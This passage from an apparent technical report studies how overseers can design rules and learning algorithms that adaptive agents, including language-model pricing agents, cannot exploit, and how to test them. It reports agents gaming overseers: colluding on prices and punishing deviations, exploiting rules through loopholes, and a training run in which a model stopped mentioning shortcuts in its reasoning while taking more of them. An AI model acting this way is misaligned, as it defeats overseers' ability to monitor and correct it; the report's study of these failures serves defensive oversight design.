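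An overseer can also learn from some agents and apply what it learns to others. Amin and colleagues note that buyers have no reason to lie if each appears only once and the seller's prices depend only on earlier buyers. Agents would have a reason to lie if they were copies of one another or had agreed to help later ones.

### Learning rules that agents can't exploit

If the overseer must keep learning from the same agents, its choice of algorithm affects how much they can gain by changing their behaviour over time. Many common no-regret algorithms are mean-based, which means they nearly always choose an action whose total payoff so far is close to the highest. Deng and colleagues showed that an opponent can earn more than its leader's payoff against any mean-based algorithm.

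In a slightly adapted version of their example, an agent chooses between two actions while an overseer chooses among three settings. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first and the overseer's second:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Action B | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The best payoff the agent can get as leader is 0. It earns a positive amount only when it plays B under setting 3. If it commits to B more than half the time, the overseer prefers setting 2, which gives the agent −2. If it commits to B half the time or less, it averages at most 0 under setting 3.

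The agent can do better by changing its behaviour. It plays A for 500 rounds, and an overseer that always picks the setting with the highest total so far chooses setting 1. The agent then switches to B. Setting 1 loses its lead after another 50 rounds, and the overseer moves to setting 3, whose total is 0. Setting 2 would now be best, but its total fell to −500 in the first half and doesn't recover until round 1,000. The agent therefore earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the game.

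The overseer's ordinary regret is zero. It earned 0 in total, and no single setting would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds. But if it had used setting 2 in the 450 rounds when it chose setting 3, it would have earned 450. Swap regret includes such improvements. For a learner $i$ that plays $a_i^t$ in round $t$, it is

$$\text{SwapRegret}_i(N)=\max_{\varphi}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(u_i(\varphi(a_i^t),a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a^t)\big)$$

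where $\varphi$ assigns a replacement to each action, which may be the action itself. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose swap regret divided by $N$ goes to zero. Hartline describes a standard method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour that converts any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent of a no-swap-regret learner can't average more than its leader's payoff per round in the long run. The reason becomes clear when the rounds are grouped by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be close to a best response to the opponent's average behaviour, since otherwise the learner would have done better by replacing it. Each group therefore looks like a game in which the opponent committed to its average behaviour and the learner responded, which can't give the opponent more than its leader's payoff.

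If the learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to prevent this kind of manipulation, so an overseer that only decides whether to switch a measure on or off needs no special algorithm. In general, however, *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) shows that a no-regret algorithm can prevent the manipulation only if it also has no swap regret.

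Finding the best way to exploit a mean-based learner can be difficult. Deng and colleagues left it as an open problem, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) examines how hard it is to compute. But an overseer can't rely on this difficulty for protection, because an agent can profit from a plan as simple as switching actions halfway through.

No-swap-regret learning doesn't stop an agent from holding out consistently. The buyer who rejects all but very low prices behaves the same way in every round, so a no-swap-regret seller also learns to offer the low price. The theorem limits the agent to its leader's payoff, which can be high.

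Swap regret also treats the agents' actions as given. If an overseer used it round by round to set the subsidy in the prisoner's dilemma, the overseer would learn to pay nothing, because a lower subsidy always leaves the overseer with more when the actions are fixed. The method is better suited to choices that affect the overseer directly, such as which agents to inspect.

Resisting manipulation isn't always in the learner's interest. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) reports that in some contract settings, both sides earn more when the learner uses an algorithm that the other side can manipulate.

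### More than one learner

The theorem by Deng and colleagues covers one learner and one opponent. A group of agents that coordinate fully can count as one opponent whose actions are the group's joint actions, so a single no-swap-regret overseer also limits the group's total gain.

Protecting learners from manipulation is harder when several of them face the same opponent, as when separate overseers each manage part of a system. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that an opponent can sometimes manipulate learners jointly even if each has no swap regret. The paper's motivating example is an online marketplace whose owner tries to exploit the sellers' pricing algorithms.

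Collina and colleagues constructed algorithms that protect the learners jointly. If all the learners use them, the opponent does as well in the long run by repeating one strategy as by changing its behaviour. The learners need to know one another's payoffs but not the opponent's. In each round they have to compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game, which can take impractically long. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Collina and colleagues also proved that no fast algorithms can provide this protection in all games.

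Learners that can share private random numbers avoid this problem because they can act as a single learner. A designer who controls several overseers should therefore let them decide together. Competing companies may be unable to do this because they may not trust each other and regulators often restrict what they can share.

Results for particular games are less demanding. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) designs learning algorithms for several bidders facing a strategic auctioneer. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) considers the opposite case, in which a leader learns how to commit against several followers of unknown types. The followers choose their best response in each round without looking ahead, so the paper's guarantees don't cover agents that try to mislead the leader.

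### Paying enough to prevent joint resistance

A fixed rule can still fail if the agents resist it together. In the earlier game, each agent earned 5 if both played A, but only 2 plus a bonus $\alpha$ at the overseer's target, B. Threats of retaliation could therefore sustain A unless $\alpha$ exceeded $3\delta$. More generally, let $g$ be how much more each agent earns per round from joint resistance than from the target, before the bonus. If the agents use the same kind of threats, the bonus must exceed $\delta g$ to prevent them from sustaining resistance.

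The margin the overseer needs therefore depends on how far its aim conflicts with the agents' common interest. In the subsidised prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the pair its highest total reward. The agents have no joint reason to resist, so a small margin is enough.

Agents that can compensate one another may resist even when some of them lose by resisting. *SoK* (2026), on economic infrastructure for decentralised agents, therefore measures collusion by a coalition's total gain. A mechanism is $(\tau,B)$-collusion-resistant if no coalition of up to $\tau$ agents can raise its members' combined expected payoff by more than $B$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a single agent gains nothing by leaving the target in the A and B game, but the pair can raise its total from 4.2 to 10. So the mechanism is resistant with $\tau=1$ and $B=0$, but with $\tau=2$ it is resistant only if $B$ is at least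 5.8. The overseer has to raise $\alpha$ to 3 to reduce $B$ to zero for the pair.

Fines can keep the intervention stable without a continuing cost. If the overseer fines each agent 5.1 whenever it plays A, B becomes dominant, and each agent gets −0.1 if both play A, less than the 2 it earns at the target. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) similarly shows that penalties deter a coalition from leaking information for profit only if the members' combined penalty is at least as large as their combined gain.

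Overseers that want honest reports face the same problem. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) calculates payments that resist collusion among the people who submit reports. In randomly generated problems with 15 agents, it found payments that resisted coalitions of seven in almost 99% of cases. Its solver couldn't handle larger groups.

Such large payments may be unnecessary if the agents learn independently and don't retaliate. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) constructs a coarse correlated equilibrium with only high prices in a pricing game, so no-regret learning alone doesn't rule out collusive prices. It also finds that learners can't collude if they avoid dominated actions. An overseer of such learners only has to make its target dominant.

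### Conditions, assumptions and costs

An overseer can combine several of these remedies, for instance by delaying its revisions and paying a larger margin in the meantime.

| Condition | Main assumption | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment for each action | The overseer knows enough about the base game to choose it | A margin above the lowest sufficient payment, and no way to correct mistakes | The overseer misjudged the game, or agents resist together |
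| Updates much slower than the agents' | Agents settle between updates and don't plan beyond the next one | Slow correction of mistakes | Agents also slow down, or look further ahead |
| Delayed response | Agents discount, and the overseer can tolerate small errors | A loss of order $\log T+H\log H$ in pricing with a fixed value, and more in some other games | Agents discount little or not at all |
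| Payments based on other agents' behaviour | Agents don't act for one another's benefit | Payments that may suit the individual agent less well | Agents coordinate or are copies of one another |
| No-swap-regret learning | Payoffs depend only on current actions | Lost gains in games where both sides benefit from manipulation; hard computation for several separate learners | Agents hold out consistently |
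| Bonus above $\delta g$ | The overseer knows how much agents gain by resisting | More than $\delta g$ per agent in every round | The target is worth less to the overseer than the payments |
| Fines larger than the gain from resisting | The overseer can take rewards away | Nothing while agents stay at the target | Agents can leave or avoid the fines |

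## Testing an overseer against agents that adapt to it

Each safeguard in the previous section relies on an assumption about the agents, such as how far ahead they look or whether they can coordinate. A designer can test these assumptions in simulation by giving the overseer progressively harder opponents. Each step changes one thing, so the designer can tell what caused a failure.

| Step | What the designer does | What it reveals |
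|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records play without the overseer | What the agents do unaided, and how much it varies between runs |
| 2 | Adds the overseer and trains naive learners | Whether the rule works on agents that don't try to influence it |
| 3 | Freezes the overseer's rule and continues training | Whether play settles once the rule stops changing |
| 4 | Lets the overseer adapt again and trains one agent to maximise its return across many of the overseer's updates | Whether one agent can profit by influencing the rule |
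| 5 | Repeats step 4 with a group that can coordinate | Whether agents can profit by resisting together |
| 6 | Switches the overseer off | Whether the improvement lasts without it |

### Running the steps

A baseline run without the overseer shows how much room there is for improvement. Ordinary Q-learners often cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma on their own, so a designer who skipped the baseline could credit the overseer with cooperation that would have arisen anyway.

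With language models, the baseline also depends on the agents' instructions. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for competing firms. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, their prices averaged 0.57 when they were warned against undermining profitability, and −0.17 when they were instead encouraged to try risky experiments and told that lower prices usually sell more. An overseer tested only with the second set of instructions would have had no high prices to correct.

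Testing with naive learners takes little compute and can reveal basic mistakes, such as a subsidy too small to outweigh the gain from defecting. It can also reveal some exploits. For example, a Q-learner that observes the previous round's moves could learn the alternating pattern under the rule that pays a subsidy after a defection.

Freezing the rule separates the agents' learning from the overseer's. If play drifts or cycles after the freeze, its earlier stability may have depended on the overseer's constant corrections. Play that stays settled can have different causes, which the designer can tell apart with a method from *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026). They copy a running market, force one agent to deviate for one round in the copy, and compare what happens next with the original.

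Tran and Yu used this method on small language models they had trained to set prices. They trained some against a rival that copied the model's last price and others against a rival that undercut it. Paired with copies of themselves, both kinds could earn 96% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The difference appeared only when Tran and Yu forced one agent to cut its price by 10%. Agents trained against the copying rival didn't react, so the cut was profitable. Among those trained against the undercutting rival, agents from four of nine training runs punished the cut enough to make it unprofitable. Only these agents would actively resist an overseer trying to bring down high prices, but the overseer couldn't identify them from profits alone.

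For step 4, the designer can use an opponent-shaping algorithm such as M-FOS. Training a model to find exploits is a stronger test than instructing it to look for them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find profitable plans under simulated regulations, and patched the rules after each exploit. In 32 simulations based on real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that were later closed in reality. The same model found 43% when it saw the growing list of patches without further training.

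The search and the patching never converged, because each patch led the model to subtler loopholes. However, Liu and colleagues scored each plan under the current rules, so their model could not gain by influencing future patches. The designer has to score the agent in step 4 on its total return over many revisions of the rule, so that influencing those revisions can affect its score.

In step 5, the agents need a way to coordinate. The designer can let them communicate or train them on their combined return. A test without communication would have missed most of the restraint shown by Cardella and Depew's groups of envelope-fillers.

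The last step shows whether the overseer can ever stop adding rewards. After Baumann and colleagues switched off their planning agent, mutual cooperation stayed high only in the stag hunt. The designer should let the agents keep learning long enough to lose any habits that no longer benefit them, then compare their behaviour with the baseline.

### The gaming gap

The gaming gap is how much more the trained agent earns than an agent that complies, meaning one that always does what the overseer wants:

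$$G=\bar V_{\text{trained}}-\bar V_{\text{comply}}$$

Both terms are average returns per round, including the overseer's payments. The two agents face the same partners and overseer. Under the rule where the overseer pays after a defection, an agent with a cooperative partner earns 4.5 per round by alternating between cooperation and defection and 3 by always cooperating, so the gap is 1.5.

Without the overseer, an agent earns 4 by always defecting against the same partner, so this gap was already 1 in the base game. The rule was meant to reduce the gap but raised it by 0.5. The designer should therefore also calculate the gap without the overseer.

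Comparing the gap before and after unfreezing the rule shows how much an agent gains by influencing the rule. For the overseer that raises a subsidy from 1.1 to 2 after a defection, freezing the subsidy at 1.1 makes cooperating the best policy. It earns 4.1 per round, so the gap is zero. Once the overseer can adapt, an agent that defects in the first round earns 5 in every later round, and the gap approaches 0.9. Freezing makes no difference for the rule that pays after a defection, because the agent exploits a formula that never changes.

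A gap near zero shows only that this training method, with these partners and this amount of training, found nothing better than complying, so a better policy may still exist. In Tran and Yu's experiments, none of the language models learned to start the price war that would have deterred an undercutting rival, although it would have been profitable. The models rarely tried it. Q-learners, which try every action, found it, but slowly. When the experimenters forced the price war into the language models' training, the models learned it, but in three of four runs they used it mostly in situations like those where it had been forced.

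The designer can check a training method by planting a known exploit and seeing whether the trained agents find it. If they can't find the payoff of 1.5 available under the rule that gives a reward after a defection, the method is unlikely to find subtler weaknesses. It is better to try several methods, since M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm but not with PPO.

Random variation can also hide a gap. Suppose that average returns per round differ between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the designer runs each agent 25 times. The standard error of the gap is then

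$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{25}+\frac{0.5^2}{25}}\approx0.14$$

so the designer can't distinguish a true gap of 0.1 from zero. Giving both agents the same random numbers reduces this error, but it works less well for some language models. When Tran and Yu copied a market without forcing a deviation, models on their own servers gave the same answers in 94–98% of calls. Models accessed through OpenAI's interface did so in only 23–45%.

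The gap also doesn't show whether the overseer is worth having. A subsidy of 10 for each act of cooperation leaves a single agent nothing to gain by defecting, but it costs the overseer 20 per round. A single agent's gap can also be zero when a group's is not, as in the earlier game where two agents could gain 5.8 per round by resisting together.

### Measuring what the agents are not rewarded for

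If the overseer rewards agents for a measure and then judges success by the same measure, the agents can improve it without improving what it stands for. For example, an overseer that rewards agents for returning to cooperation might count how often they return after defecting. An agent that alternates between cooperating and defecting returns after every defection, so it gets a perfect score while defecting in half of all rounds.

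Google found a similar problem when training a language model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would look like success to anyone who monitored only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

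Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's full safety report. Features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. This was a small run with one model, so it can't show how a group of agents would respond to an overseer. It does show that training can unintentionally stop a penalised signal from revealing the behaviour it used to reveal.

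Adding more measures may help, but perhaps not against very capable agents. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes how agents move effort from things the evaluator doesn't check to things it does check. It also conjectures that a sufficiently capable agent would produce work that is harder to evaluate, and could do so faster than the evaluator improves.

The designer should therefore choose an outcome measure before training and keep it out of both the agents' rewards and the data the overseer uses to set its rule. For example, in a pricing game where the overseer fines suspicious production patterns, the designer could measure what customers pay.

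### Language-model firms under fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments with fines. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much to make of each of two products. Each firm could make one product more cheaply than the other firm. Left alone, such firms often divide the market, each dominating one product.

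A monitoring program looked for this pattern and for suspiciously coordinated changes in production. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could see their status, the kinds of behaviour the program monitored and advice on how to regain good standing. The experimenters compared this system with no rule and with a written ban that carried no penalties. They ran each condition 90 times, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing against themselves and each other.

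| Average over 90 runs | No rule | Written ban | Fines and suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect, while the fines reduced the collusion score for every combination of models. But the fines didn't deter the firms from the start. The program sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines. The models' parameters stayed fixed, but the firms could adapt within a run because they kept written plans and lessons from earlier rounds.

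It is less clear what the firms adapted to. The collusion score combines specialisation and market concentration, two of the patterns that led to fines. If the firms cut production to the monopoly level and each made half of both products, they would receive the lowest collusion score even though customers would pay monopoly prices. The program might still have fined them, because it also checked for firms producing unusually similar amounts.

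Excess specialisation fell by 80%, but total profit fell by only 16%, and the fines may account for part of the fall in profit. Competitive firms also make profits, so these figures don't prove that the firms gamed the rule. Prices would be a better test of whether customers benefited.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterrence. If $p$ is the probability that the evidence leads to sanctions, $S$ the expected loss from them and $\Delta\pi$ the gain from colluding for a round, the sanctions deter collusion when

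$$pS\ge\Delta\pi$$

With a gain of 500 and a one-in-four chance of being sanctioned, the expected loss from a sanction would have to be at least 2,000 to offset the gain. But an agent that learns what triggers sanctions can lower that chance. Warnings in this experiment cost nothing and expired after a time, so a firm might collude until it received a warning, behave well until the warning expired, and then start again. This would resemble the alternating agent in the prisoner's dilemma. The number of fines suggests that the firms hadn't mastered such a strategy, but they weren't trained to find one. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may game fixed thresholds, and recommend testing for cycles that cost nothing.

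Garra instead kept the rule secret. The penalty grew with a firm's accumulated overcharging and with the estimated probability of detection, and the agents saw only their profit after the deduction. With the instructions that produced high prices, the results were:

| | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
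| Hidden penalty | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |

Garra searched the agents' written plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had recognised the rule. They seem to have responded to lower profits as naive learners would. The experiment is therefore closest to step 2 and doesn't show how the penalty would work on agents that understood it. It also had only seven runs per condition and used the same model throughout.

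Hiding the rule may not prevent gaming if the overseer also influences which agents survive, because selection can adapt the population to the rule without any agent discovering it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents didn't know how payment worked and received no feedback. Selection still produced agents that used fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and gave less accurate answers.

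### When agents choose or run the institution

Sanctions can also fail because agents avoid the institution that imposes them. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute to a common pool, which grew by 60% before its members shared it equally. Before contributing, agents chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. These are some of the results for models that are now old:

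| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The o1-mini agents mostly avoided sanctions by staying out of the group that used them. Given their contributions, the o3-mini agents at the high reasoning setting would have earned about 47.5 tokens per round without sanctions, but they earned only 37. That is less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

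Access to punishment didn't help the language models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) either. Punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human version of its public goods game, but contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among language models of several sizes. Agents that contributed more also tended to be punished more, which discourages the contributions that punishment is supposed to encourage. A designer who lets agents enforce the rules therefore has to check whom they punish.

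In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could propose rules and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, this ability raised the share of communities in which everyone survived by 22.5 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared when there weren't enough fish to support all five agents. The designer should therefore test the overseer under scarcity as well as under normal conditions.

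In *CoopEval*, all six models defected in the unmodified games, and the most effective remedies were contracts in which players paid one another and mediators that chose actions on their behalf. *CoopEval* also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, and this selection increased cooperation under these mechanisms. The models didn't learn during the simulation, and the mechanisms' rules didn't change in response to the models' behavior. A similar simulation could supplement step 5 for an overseer whose agents compete for survival, but it can't replace training agents against the overseer's updates.
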